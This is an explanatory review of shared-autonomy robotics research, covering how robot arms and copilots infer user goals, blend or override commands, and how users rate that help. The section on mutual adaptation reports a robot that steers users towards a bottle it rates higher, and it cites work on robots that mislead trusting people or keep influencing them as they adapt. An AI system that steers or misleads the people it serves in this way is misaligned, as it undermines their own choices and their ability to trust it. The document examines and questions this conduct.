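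Javdani and colleagues simplified the calculation further by assuming that the user will stop giving commands and the robot will finish alone. The robot then does not have to predict her later mistakes. They also allowed for several ways to grasp the same object. In one of their illustrations, a ball has 16 possible grasps, and the cost of reaching the ball is the lowest cost among those grasps.

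A robot that expects to learn the goal after one step never moves or asks a question just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, since people find it frustrating when a robot treats them as a source of answers, and they will be giving commands anyway. It is a disadvantage when commands are slow or unreliable. A single question about the cup's colour might then save many corrections, but the method gives the question no value because it assumes the robot will learn the answer without asking.

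### Speed and preference

Dragan and Srinivasa tested blending with eight people who steered a robot arm with tracked body movements. Two objects stood on a table, and the target was always the farther one, so a predictor that chose the nearest object would start out wrong. The experiment varied how aggressive the help was, whether the prediction was correct and how hard the task was. Aggressive help was preferable on hard tasks, while opinions were split on easier ones.

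Dragan and Srinivasa use this result to explain an apparent contradiction in earlier research. You and Hauser had found that people preferred full automation, in which they only clicked on a goal, for a complex movement problem in simulation. Kim and colleagues had found that people preferred manual control for tasks such as grasping. Automation was much more efficient for the movement problem, but the two modes took about the same time for the tasks Kim and colleagues studied. On this account, people will give up control if automation saves them enough time.

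The first test of hindsight optimisation did not fit this account. Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used two joysticks to make a robot arm pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They picked up each object once with the hindsight method and once with blending, and half of them used the hindsight method first. Both systems predicted the goal in the same way. The hindsight method helped from the first moment, but blending used the distance formula, so it gave no help at the start.

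People finished significantly faster with the hindsight method (p = 0.006), used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021) and recognised that they could work faster with it. Yet when asked whether they would like to use each method, they gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and the hindsight method 4.1. When they compared the two directly on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the hindsight method), with 4 meaning no preference, the average was 2.9. Neither preference result was statistically significant, so the study does not establish that people prefer blending, but it does show that a gain in speed was not enough to make them prefer the faster system.

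Loss of control is a likely reason. Participants felt more in control with blending, and one who had become faster with the hindsight method still disliked feeling that it had a mind of its own. Ratings of the two systems differed less on whether the robot did what participants wanted. So the robot probably made movements that some participants found acceptable but did not feel they had made themselves.

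The recorded movements show that people worked with the same assistant in two ways. Some people who preferred the hindsight method let the robot do most of the reaching and entered only enough commands to direct it to the right object. One never used the joystick along one axis, because the robot's help along that axis always moved the arm towards all three objects. People who preferred blending often entered commands that opposed the robot's help. Javdani and colleagues recalculated the help for one such user as if the robot had been given the goal, and some of it still opposed the user's commands, so a better guess about the object would not have removed the conflict. The user apparently wanted to reach the object by a different path.

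This also conflicts with the model's assumption that people give each command as if they were working without help. The literal robot in the block-building example made the same assumption. A person who has learned to leave one direction to the robot gives different commands than they would alone, so the robot may misread them. Javdani and colleagues suggest that practice or an explanation of the method might change people's preferences. One participant reported coming to prefer the method slightly after learning how it behaved.

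A 2018 extension of the method also covered teams in which the person and the robot move separately. Compared with methods that predict one goal and then act on it, the hindsight approach again reached goals faster with less user input, and it reduced waiting and collisions. Acting on all the probabilities therefore helps even when the person and the robot don't share a single arm.

### How much help to give an uncertain goal

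Farhadi and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the best robot share λ in a blending system falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, and grows as constraints such as nearby obstacles become tighter.

Suppose a blue cup is one unit to the left of the gripper and a red cup is one unit to the right. The user enters no sideways movement, and the robot proposes moving one unit left. If the loss is the squared distance between the gripper and the cup she wants, the best share of the robot's proposed movement to carry out is λ = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that she wants the blue cup. This share is 0.2 when p is 60 percent, 0.8 when p is 90 percent, and 1 when the robot is certain she wants the blue cup. A larger share would bring the gripper closer to the blue cup, but would make the result worse if she wants the red one.

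The proof assumes that, for each goal, the benefit of help changes smoothly with λ and curves downwards near its peak. It also assumes that help never becomes less valuable as constraints tighten, which comes close to assuming the second half of the result. A single number represents uncertainty, ranging from probability spread evenly across the goals to probability concentrated on the true one, so the theorem does not cover a robot that becomes increasingly confident in the wrong goal.

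An appendix adds the assumption that extra help is more useful for the true goal than for the possible goals on average. This does not hold in the first cup example, where a forward step is equally useful for both cups. Javdani and colleagues' method can therefore help fully there, even when both cups are equally likely to be the goal. A designer who reduced help whenever the goal was uncertain would lose this benefit. It would be better to reduce help only to the extent that the possible goals require different movements.

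Farhadi and colleagues built BRACE, a system that learns to set λ from the goal probabilities and the surroundings. Twelve people used a game controller to move a cursor to targets among obstacles, with BRACE and under four other conditions.

| Condition | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| Copilot of Reddy and colleagues | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| Copilot that steps in only when it rates its own action higher | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
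| Share set by the user | 86.8% | 4.50 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

The robot's share averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. Here people generally did like the faster help, and BRACE received the best overall ratings, though a few participants preferred to steer unaided. Farhadi and colleagues attribute much of the satisfaction to the display, which showed the inferred goal and the current amount of help. The display may therefore have raised the ratings as much as the rule for setting λ did. Letting users set their own share (examined in a later case) was slower and less successful in this test.

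The robot-arm experiments simulated both the arms and the people. In the most realistic one, an arm had to place a cube in one of three similar bins. BRACE succeeded in 86 percent of attempts, compared with 74 and 68 percent for the two copilots. The results support the design on a task with an ambiguous goal, but they do not show how people would feel about using it on a real arm.

### Planning ahead as the goal becomes clearer

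*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) combines goal probabilities with *model predictive control*, in which a robot plans several steps ahead and revises the plan as new information arrives. The robot infers the goal from the user's joystick movements and gaze on the screen. Its plan must stay within speed limits and keep a minimum distance from obstacles, which simple averaging does not ensure.

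Each plan balances closeness to the user's commanded position against closeness to the possible goals. The weight on the command is the *normalised entropy* of the goal probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. If two cups have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the weight is 0.97, so the robot follows the command almost exactly. At 90 and 10 percent the weight is 0.47, and at 99 and 1 percent it is 0.08.

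This is cautious compared with the simple case above, where the robot should take a share of 0.2 at 60 percent and 0.8 at 90 percent. Some of the averaging problem remains. The plan penalises squared distance to each cup in proportion to that cup's probability, which pulls the gripper towards a point between them. If the cups are 40 centimetres apart and the blue cup has a probability of 90 percent, that point is 4 centimetres from the blue cup, towards the red one. The error disappears as the robot becomes certain.

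Twenty people used a real robot arm to take three items, in a fixed order, out of a container. They did this with the entropy-based controller and with two other predictive controllers that set the amount of help by distance. Each item took an average of 4.40 seconds with the entropy-based controller, compared with 11.22 and 24.70 seconds with the others, and required at least 60 percent less joystick input. The slowest controller did badly because the objects were close together and it could pull the arm towards the wrong one. The study did not test the arm without assistance, so it does not show how much any of the three controllers helped.

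People rated their sense of control at 5.65 out of 7 with the entropy-based controller and 5.80 with the next fastest controller, which left them in full control until the gripper came close to a target specified in advance. Genua and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on any of the ten questions about control and workload. In this case, reducing the time by more than half neither raised nor lowered people's ratings of the system.

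The system can return control to the user if new evidence makes the goal less certain, but this takes longer the more confident it has become. In the cup example, five pushes to the left would raise the probability of blue to 88 percent, and it would take five to the right to bring it back to 50. Javdani and colleagues' model assumes that the goal stays the same during a reach, so it initially treats a change of mind as a series of mistakes. Genua and colleagues' update also multiplies the previous probabilities by new evidence, so a goal that the robot has nearly ruled out recovers slowly. Eye movements could speed this up, since people often look at an object before reaching for it. But people in the experiment only chose one item after another, and Genua and colleagues report no test in which someone changed their mind halfway through a reach.

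### A pretrained model in the user's home

Zhou and colleagues, whose averaging rules appeared in the first section, did without goal inference. Their vision-language-action model already has the task in its written instruction, but it may still carry out the wrong one or get stuck, and the user then has to correct it. Besides success rates, the study measured how long successful attempts took and how people ranked the systems. The results on the real arm were:

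| Rule | Time per successful attempt | Workload, from 0 to 100 | First-place votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 42.4 s | 53.8 | 0 |
| Fixed half share | 34.4 s | 38.5 | 4 |
| Takeover | 37.8 s | 36.2 | 6 |
| Share set by agreement | 36.1 s | 41.2 | 3 |

The model working alone took 44.8 seconds on the few attempts that succeeded, and participants did not rank it. Assistance was faster than direct control and better liked, since no participant ranked direct control first. But the most popular rule on the real arm was takeover, the slowest of the three sharing rules. People seem to have welcomed a robot that worked by itself as long as it gave them full control when they stepped in.

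In simulation, the rule that set the share by agreement received seven of the 14 first-place votes and takeover received six.

Zhou and colleagues also tested ten altered simulation tasks with an expert operator. The model alone succeeded in 15.0 percent of attempts, direct control in 98.8 percent, and the sharing rules in 92.6 to 97.4 percent. With sharing, successful attempts took 11.1 to 13.2 seconds, compared with 46.0 seconds under direct control, and the operator had to give input for at most 30 percent of the steps. Sharing saved the expert time and effort, but it had little room to improve the success rate, which was already near 100 percent under direct control.

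The trial in a user's home had a different result. The user, a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia who was highly experienced with robot arms, operated large joysticks and buttons with his shoulders. On the real arm, sharing control reduced his task time by 15.5 percent and left his success rate unchanged. But he ranked direct control first, both on the real arm and in simulation. He rated the workload of direct control on the real arm at 27.5, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the sharing rules.

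His rating for direct control was about half the average in the larger study, while his ratings for shared control were close to the average. The assistant could therefore save him little effort, and supervising it may have added some. Zhou and colleagues did not train him with the sharing rules or tell him which one was active, so his preference might change with practice. He is only one person, but he is much more like the intended users of these arms than the participants without disabilities in the main study.

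## A robot arm whose user wants an object it rates worse or does not know

A user steers a robot arm towards the left of two bottles, but the robot rates the one on the right higher, perhaps because the left bottle is too heavy or its position estimate is less certain. The hindsight method would help her reach the left bottle, since it treats her choice of goal as correct. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, built a robot that first tries to change the user's mind. It pulls towards the bottle it rates higher if she seems willing to switch, and gives in if she insists. More than half of the people who used it ended at the bottle they had not chosen, and it is debatable whether this counts as help or manipulation.

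The robot can also fail in the opposite way, when the user wants something that is missing from its list of goals. It then has no better goal to offer, so it should detect this and return control to the user.

### Guiding the willing and giving in to the rest

In this design, the robot treats the user's joystick commands only as evidence of what she wants, and they do not move the arm directly. A robot that maximised the task reward alone would therefore go to the right bottle whatever she did. To prevent this, Nikolaidis and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward for every step on which she would see the robot heading for a goal other than hers. The penalty represents lost trust, which may lead people to stop using the robot.

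Whether the pull is worth this penalty depends on her *adaptability*, the probability that she switches to the robot's goal after seeing the robot move towards it. The robot starts with five possible values, treats them as equally likely, and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule while also estimating her goal. Suppose her initial goal is known to be the left bottle. If the robot moves clearly to the right, her next command shows whether she has switched. The probability that she keeps her original goal is one minus her adaptability, so a person with an adaptability of 0.25 keeps it with probability 0.75.

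| Adaptability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| After she insists once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| After she insists twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
| If she switches at once | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

Real commands are less clear. If one push in ten were a slip in the wrong direction, the first push to the left would lower the average only to 0.30. As in the cup example, a push forward would be no evidence either way.

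In the experiment, the better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32 points. If later rewards count as much as early ones, a robot that puts the chance of the user switching at zero should keep pulling only when three steps or fewer remain. A fourth step would bring the total penalty to 1.28 points, more than the one point gained by getting the better bottle. If she has an even chance of switching after each step, the disagreement should last at most two steps on average, for a penalty of at most 0.64 points, so pulling is worthwhile at any distance.

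The robot does not always yield to the user. Some simulated users with an adaptability of 0 still ended at the better bottle, because they began by pushing forward. By the time the robot had recognised them as stubborn, it was so close to the better bottle that it kept going towards it.

A small change in the penalty could turn a robot that yields to the user into one that never does. In simulations reported in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, 2017), a robot with a penalty below 0.32 went to the better bottle every time, whatever the user did. At 0.45 or above, it almost always followed the user.

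### The experiment with two bottles

Nikolaidis and colleagues had 51 people clear two bottles off a table with a real robot arm. Each person said which bottle they wanted first, and the researchers then set the robot to rate the other one higher. Each person did the task three times with one of three versions of the robot: one that always complied, one that adapted, and one that always went to the bottle it rated higher.

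Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, 12 guided it to the other bottle at least once, and nine did so on the last attempt. Only two of the 17 people with the compliant robot ever changed goals. The robot's behaviour therefore caused most of the switching. In interviews, only one of the people who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5. Trust and ratings of how well person and robot worked together were both significantly higher for the adaptive robot than for the robot that never complied. Neither rating differed significantly between the adaptive and the compliant robot, but with groups of 16 and 17, the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust. Surprise may account for some of the lower trust in the robot that never complied, because the researchers warned the other two groups that the robot might not follow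 their inputs but do not report warning the group that used this one.

A more basic limit is that the "better" bottle was whichever one the participant had not picked. Its extra point existed only in the robot's reward function, so the experiment measured how often people gave way, not whether giving way benefited them.

### Whether this is manipulation

*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) treats subtle nudging by robots as manipulation that undermines a person's ability to make their own decisions, especially if they are unaware of it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes manipulation as influence that disregards or works against the user's interests. Steering someone away from a bottle too heavy to lift would not be manipulation under the second description, but it could be under the first if she did not know what the robot was doing.

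The main reply is that the arm will move left if she keeps pushing that way, without her having to argue or find a setting. People learn this. In one of Nikolaidis's online experiments, participants chose which way to turn a table they were carrying with a robot, then had to pass a robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79 percent insisted again in the hallway. One explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground".

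But this protection varies between people. In another table-carrying experiment, with 43 people, those who gave way tended to have trusted the robot more at the start and felt less sure of their own ability. Deferring makes sense if the robot's choice is better, but these people are also the least likely to resist a worse one.

The robot's reason for yielding is also questionable, because it yields to preserve trust and does not treat her insistence as possible evidence about the bottles. If the left one holds her medicine, the robot's rating omits something that matters to her, as in the supervision model with missing features. Insisting gets her the bottle but does not change the rating, so she may have to insist again next time.

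People who give way have not necessarily been persuaded. In a further experiment with 151 people, Nikolaidis let the table-carrying robot speak. With a silent robot, 60 percent of participants switched to its preferred direction. When the robot could also tell them which way to turn, without giving a reason, all of them switched, and their trust was about the same. When it instead said that it thought it knew the best way, 79 percent switched, which was not significantly more than with the silent robot. Some participants doubted this statement, which they could not check.

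High trust ratings do not refute the objection, because a person whom a robot had manipulated might also report trusting it. In *Planning with trust for human-robot collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues tested a robot that estimated people's trust and used the estimate to plan its actions, with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. The robot improved the team's performance, but the results also suggested that maximising trust for its own sake may not improve it. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) describes a worse possibility, in which ordinary optimisation can lead a robot to mislead a person without being designed to, when its objective differs from hers and it models her as trusting.

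Experience with a robot is not a dependable safeguard against being steered by it. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that earlier methods of influence lost their effect as people adapted to the robot or began to ignore it. But the researchers also built robots that predict this adaptation, and these kept their influence better over more than 25 interactions.

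Showing the user the robot's reasoning looks more promising. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) tested a display of the probability the robot assigned to each possible goal, with 25 people online and 10 using a real arm. People were more likely to give up control when the robot had guessed their goal correctly and to intervene when it had not. Besides its guess about the user's goal, the bottle robot would have to show which bottle it rated higher and why, for example that the left bottle is too heavy, so that she could judge the reason herself.

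The experiments show that many people will follow a robot's lead to a different goal and still rate the robot as trustworthy. They leave open whether those people benefited, or would have approved of the steering if they had understood it. In a better test, researchers would use a bottle that really is worse for the participant, explain the problem to half the group, and ask everyone afterwards which bottle they would choose.

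### A goal that is not on the list

Now suppose she wants a glass, but the robot's list of possible goals contains only a blue cup and a red cup. The robot can't detect this from its goal probabilities, because they always add up to 1 across the goals on the list. If her movements fit the blue cup badly and the red cup even worse, the robot can still assign the blue cup a probability close to 1.

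*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, by Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, presents a robot that checks how well each goal explains her commands on its own. For every known goal, it calculates the extra cost of her route compared with the best path from the start, like the detour in the previous case. Apart from a constant that keeps the result finite when she steers perfectly, the robot's confidence in a goal is:

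confidence = (number of time steps × dimensions of each command) / (2 × extra cost)

The formula includes the number of time steps because small errors add up even when someone is steering towards a known goal. Confidence in a goal is the robot's estimate of how reliably the user would be steering if she wanted that goal. Zurek and colleagues call it β, but a high value here means few errors, whereas a high β in the earlier cases meant many. When confidence in the most likely goal is above 1, the robot's share of control, λ, is 1 − 1/confidence. Otherwise λ is 0 and she has full control.

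After eight time steps in three dimensions, for example, confidence is 12 divided by the extra cost. The last column below gives the probability that a robot assigns to the blue cup if it assumes a confidence of 1 in every goal.

| What she is reaching for | Extra cost, blue | Extra cost, red | Confidence in blue | Robot share λ | Probability of blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blue cup | 3 | 15 | 4 | 0.75 | over 99.99% |
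| The unlisted glass | 12 | 24 | 1 | 0 | over 99.99% |

The probability is the same in both rows because it depends only on the difference between the two extra costs.

If confidence in every goal falls below a threshold, the robot asks her to demonstrate what she wants. Zurek and colleagues explain that it then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a cost function that would explain her behaviour, and adds that function to its list. The same method can represent a skill, such as pouring, as well as a place to reach.

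Zurek and colleagues first tried this with a simulated arm under expert control. The tasks were to reach a known goal, reach an unknown one, and pour from a cup at an unknown place. On the two unfamiliar tasks, the path passed near a known goal. A robot that blended its commands with the operator's and set its share of control by distance treated that goal as the target and moved towards it, so the operator had to steer against the robot. The confidence-based robot left the operator in full control. The researchers also replayed an ideal path to the unknown goal and found that a rule based on goal probabilities would soon have taken all control from the user.

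Eleven people then did the same tasks by keyboard, also in simulation. On the known goal, both assistants reduced effort and error compared with no help. On the unfamiliar tasks, the confidence-based robot required significantly less effort than blending and led to smaller errors, but before it had learned anything, it was hardly different from no assistant. After people gave five demonstrations of each new task, the robot saved effort on both and made the pouring movement more efficient, but it did not make reaching the new goal more accurate. People rated help on these tasks highly only after the robot had learned.

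Smoothness was a misleading measure in the pouring task. Blending produced the smoothest movements, apparently because it forced people towards the wrong goal and stopped them from pouring at all.

Zurek and colleagues note that a very unsteady user who wants a known object may look to the robot like someone attempting a new task. The robot would then withdraw its help from a person who particularly needs it. Teaching the robot a new task is also an obstacle, since the user has to demonstrate it without assistance. The 11 participants were mostly young men with technical backgrounds, so the study gives little idea of how often either problem would arise among the people these arms are meant to serve.

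A robot can avoid some of this by finding goals itself. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, put a camera on the gripper of a real arm and treated every object it detected as a possible goal. In tests with 18 people, this worked about as well as giving the robot a correct list of goals in advance. When the list was wrong or incomplete, the assistant that relied on it frustrated and hindered users. The camera method needs no demonstrations, but it only identifies objects to grasp, so it would not detect that someone wants to pour.

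Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a large language model to suggest what the user might want next, such as putting food in an oven she has just opened. The model receives a description of the scene and of the goals already completed or rejected. The robot uses the user's commands to choose among the suggestions and returns full control to her if none fits. Twelve people spent less time steering and were more satisfied with this system than with earlier assistants. The language model also writes the code for the movements, which were not always precise enough, so people still had to correct them by hand.

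## A copilot that takes the acceptable action closest to the pilot's

The assistants in the last two cases needed a list of possible goals, or a way to add to one. The copilot of Reddy and colleagues, who call the user the pilot, can work without a list. It learns by trial and error which actions lead to success given the pilot's input, then executes the action most like the pilot's command among those that are good enough. People landed a spacecraft in a video game, and a real drone, far more successfully with this copilot than without it. But the experiments did not test whether people do better with this copilot than with one that always takes the best action. Later designs mostly change how the copilot decides when to intervene.

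### The rule

At each moment, the copilot estimates a value for every available action. It subtracts the lowest value from all of them, so the worst action scores 0. It then discards every action that scores less than (1 − α) times the best score, where α is the tolerance, and executes the remaining action closest to the pilot's command.

Suppose a pilot can push a craft left or right with side thrusters and turn a main engine on or off. The action closest to the pilot's command is the one that matches it on the most controls. The pilot enters left with the engine on, an action worth 6 points.

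| Action | Value | Controls that match the command | α = 0.2 (minimum 8) | α = 0.5 (minimum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, engine off | 10 | 0 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Left, engine off | 9 | 1 | Executed | Acceptable |
| Left, engine on (the command) | 6 | 2 | Blocked | Executed |
| Right, engine on | 0 | 1 | Blocked | Blocked |

With α at 0.2, the copilot blocks the command and executes the action worth 9 instead of the best one. This action turns the engine off but still pushes left, as the pilot wanted. With α at 0.5, the copilot executes the command unchanged.

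The subtraction matters because only the differences between values should affect the choice. Without it, adding 100 points to every value in the table would make 80 percent of the best value 88, and all four actions would pass. The rule would also reject every action if all the values were negative.

However, the subtraction also makes the standard depend on the worst action available. Suppose the actions have values of 10, 9.9, 9.6 and 9, and the pilot chooses the 9.6. An α of 0.2 blocks this command, although it would lose only 0.4 points. If the values are 10, 9, 6 and −90, the same α allows the 6, because subtracting the lowest value gives it a score of 96 out of 100. The copilot can therefore be stricter when the actions differ little in value than when one of them is catastrophic.

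The values come from a neural network that receives the craft's instrument readings and the pilot's current command. The command changes the estimated values, since a push to the left is evidence that the pilot wants to land on the left, and it also determines which acceptable action is closest. In the landing game, the network learns from a reward that adds the designers' penalties for speed and tilt to a large reward for landing at the intended site or a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen. The measure of the "best" action therefore combines the pilot's goal with the designers' idea of safe flying.

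### Why the copilot does not simply take the best action

The main reason is the warning by Reddy and colleagues that people give worse commands to an assistant that keeps ignoring them. If a pilot presses left and the craft drifts right, for example, she can't tell whether to press longer, press something else or let go. This copilot needs good commands, because it has no other way to find out where she wants to land. (A pilot can also be wrong about what the controls do, which is the subject of the next case.)

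This approach also helps when the pilot already flies well and needs only small corrections. Reddy and colleagues point out that with a high enough α, a copilot that is still learning changes little, so the team starts at about the pilot's level instead of flying at random.

The paper cites a robot-teaching study as evidence that people rely on feedback from their actions. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked ten people to teach a robot to separate one object from a cluster. In one method, people drove the robot themselves. In the other, they watched the robot try and entered corrections without seeing them carried out. After 60 demonstrations, the robot succeeded 60 percent of the time when taught by driving and 40 percent when taught by corrections.

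This evidence fits the argument but is indirect, since nobody in the study shared control of the robot. The corrections also dealt with situations that the robot's own mistakes had created. Those can be harder to get out of, so missing feedback may not explain the whole gap.

### Simulated pilots in Lunar Lander

In the game Lunar Lander, the pilot must land a spacecraft between two flags, using two side thrusters and a main engine. The flags appear in a different place each time. The pilot can see them, but the copilot receives only the craft's position, speed and angle and whether its legs are touching the ground.

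Reddy and colleagues began with three simulated pilots. The laggy pilot plays well but has an 85 percent chance of repeating its previous action at each step, like someone with slow reactions. The noisy pilot takes a random action 30 percent of the time. The sensor pilot fires the side thrusters towards the flags and never uses the main engine, so its actions indicate where to go but it cannot land.

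| Pilot | Success alone | Crashes alone | Success with copilot | Crashes with copilot | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15.0% | 75.0% | 28.7% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| Noisy | 15.0% | 70.0% | 24.0% | 16.0% | 0.5 |
| Sensor | 0% | 100% | 6.0% | 65.0% | 0.2 |
| None | – | – | 2.6% | 15.6% | 0 |

For comparison, a simulated pilot that could see the flags and made no deliberate errors landed in 72 percent of games. The copilot was better at preventing crashes than at landing. When it flew without a pilot, it neither crashed nor landed between the flags in about four out of five games.

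In a separate test, Reddy and colleagues varied α and adjusted the reward to help the sensor pilot. The best α was 0 for the sensor pilot and about 0.5 for the other two. This makes sense because carrying out the sensor pilot's commands would be disastrous, even though they are useful as signals. The laggy and noisy pilots often enter good commands, so a copilot that cannot see the flags does better when it leaves many of those commands unchanged.

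These results support following the pilot. An α of 0.5 probably works better here because the simulated pilots have access to the flags' locations and the copilot's value estimates are imperfect. Reddy and colleagues' explanation, that overriding pilots confuses them, does not apply to simulated pilots.

The copilot also has to suit its pilot. In another run, the sensor pilot landed in 46 percent of games with a copilot trained on its own play, but never with one trained on the laggy pilot's. The laggy pilot did almost as well with a copilot trained without a pilot (29 percent) as with one trained on its own play (31 percent). But the noisy pilot succeeded in only 4 percent of games with the copilot trained without a pilot, fewer than it managed alone in the first test.

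If the copilot knows the possible landing sites, it can infer the pilot's goal first, as the robot arms did. When it also had an accurate enough model of the pilot, this worked better for the laggy pilot than feeding the raw commands into the network.

### Twelve players and four drone pilots

After 20 practice games, twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot, with half of them starting with the copilot. The standard game was too hard for people, so Reddy and colleagues strengthened the craft's legs. They trained the copilot first without a pilot and then on data from human play. They set α to 0.6, which they judged right for the game and the average player, but α dropped to 0 whenever the player pressed no key. A separate key let players command the craft to do nothing.

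Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot than alone. The teams also landed significantly more often than the copilot did by itself, but they crashed significantly more often. Some of those extra crashes may have come from trying to land, since a copilot that hovers until time runs out does not crash. With α at 0.6, the copilot also allowed commands that it rated well below the best, and some of these may have caused crashes.

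Players found that the copilot helped them avoid crashes but was somewhat inconsistent. They also found that it steadied the craft too aggressively, which slowed the descent. The inconsistency matters because the rule is supposed to let people see the effects of their commands. The copilot can accept a key press at one moment and reject the same key press at the next, depending on values the player cannot see.

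In the second study, four people flew a real four-rotor drone. They had 30 seconds to land on a small pad with the camera pointing at a particular object, such as a red chair. They could see only through the drone's camera, which made the pad hard to find. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the pilot had to face. People rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with the copilot, and they succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less. As in the game, pilot and copilot together succeeded more often than the copilot alone but also crashed more often. Because there were only four participants, Reddy and colleagues treat this evidence as mainly anecdotal.

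The drone study did not really test the rule, because the copilot never had to choose an acceptable action close to a command it had rejected. The study set α to 1 while the user pressed a key, which let the drone execute any command, and to 0 otherwise, which made it take the action the copilot rated best. Control therefore alternated between the person and the copilot, much as it did under the takeover rule that Zhou and colleagues later tested on a robot arm.

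The study recorded when people gave commands, which is evidence of how engaged they were. When people flew alone, they gave commands at a steady rate throughout the flight. With the copilot, they first turned the drone to face the object, then stopped giving commands and let the copilot fly to the pad. This looks more like a sensible division of labour than a loss of interest, because they kept doing the part that only they could do. The design also encouraged them to stop giving commands, because pressing any key stopped the copilot's help. We therefore can't tell from this how much people would have contributed if the copilot had kept helping while they steered.

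The results show that this copilot helped people. Neither study had people fly with α at 0 throughout, so the results do not show whether the copilot helped more than an always-optimal one would have, or whether it led people to give better commands. They also do not show whether people flew better afterwards without help, a question covered in a later case with simulated students in the same game.

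### Limits on how often the copilot intervenes

The α rule needs a finite list of actions, which suits key presses but not a joystick. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) removed this restriction. Its copilot adds a correction to the pilot's command and learns to keep it as small as possible while meeting requirements that apply whatever the pilot's goal. The copilot significantly improved the performance of human and simulated pilots in Lunar Lander and a simulated drone task.

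Users also cannot tell from α how often the copilot will overrule them. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) tried to control this directly in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*. One of their copilots can override up to a fixed number of commands per game, after which it must accept every command. A second loses a fixed number of points for each override. A third adjusts this penalty during training to approach a target, such as overriding 10 percent of commands.

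A penalty gives different results from a tolerance. Suppose each override subtracts 2 points, and the values already account for later penalties. When the pilot chooses the 9.6 from 10, 9.9, 9.6 and 9, an override would gain at most 0.4 points, so the copilot accepts the command. When she chooses the 6 from 10, 9, 6 and −90, an override gains 4, so the copilot intervenes. This corrects both of the odd decisions that the α rule made with these values. But every override carries the same penalty, so a copilot that intervenes gains nothing by staying close to the command. In the first example it would push right with the engine off, matching the pilot on neither control.

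Tan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated player crossing a small grid, where reaching the exit earns 10 points and stepping into water loses 10. With a high penalty for intervening, the copilot intervened only when the player was about to step into the water. As the penalty fell, it also began to guide the player towards the exit.

They then compared their copilots with the α rule in Lunar Lander and *Super Mario Bros.*, using only simulated pilots. The fixed penalty gave the best results for a given number of overrides in almost all tests. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it came close to the maximum score while overriding 21 percent of commands. In Lunar Lander, the α rule sometimes overrode the sensor pilot unnecessarily when it was above the landing site and doing nothing.

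The budget worked about as well as the α rule for most pilots but very poorly for the laggy one, whose games lasted longer and needed more overrides. The self-adjusting penalty improved scores without manual tuning, but it tended to override often even when its target was low, so a user who asked to lose control no more than 10 percent of the time could lose it much more often. These experiments show how to improve performance with fewer overrides, but no people took part, so whether users would feel more in control remains untested.

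### Intervening only when every possible goal agrees

Even a few overrides can be harmful if the copilot has the wrong goal. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (interventional diffusion assistance), McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore allow an override only if the copilot's action is better than the pilot's command for every goal the pilot might have.

Suppose a pilot has two possible landing sites. She pushes left, which is worth 8 points if she wants the left site and 3 if she wants the right one. The copilot proposes pushing right, which is worth 3 if she wants the left site and 8 if she wants the right one. The copilot's action is better for only one site, so it leaves her command alone. A moment later, the craft starts to tip and the pilot enters a command that would turn it over, which is worth −50 wherever she wants to land. The copilot proposes straightening up, which is worth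 4 for either site. It intervenes because its action is better for both sites.

The rule has no tolerance to set, and the copilot does not have to guess which site the pilot wants. It does need good estimates of each action's value for each goal, which McMahan and colleagues obtain by first training an expert program that can see the goal. A single goal can also block an otherwise useful correction. The size of the improvement does not matter, so the copilot may replace a command worth 9.9 for every goal with an action worth 10.

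McMahan and colleagues proved that the team does at least as well as the pilot if the pilot is nearly optimal, and at least as well as the copilot if the pilot is very poor. Most people are somewhere in between. In simulations of Lunar Lander, the rule raised the noisy pilot's success from 21 to 83 percent and the laggy pilot's from 61 to 100 percent, while the expert's stayed at 100 percent. A penalty copilot like that of Tan and colleagues reached 58 percent with the noisy pilot and 76 percent with the laggy one. The same kind of neural network reached 83 and 96 percent under the every-goal rule.

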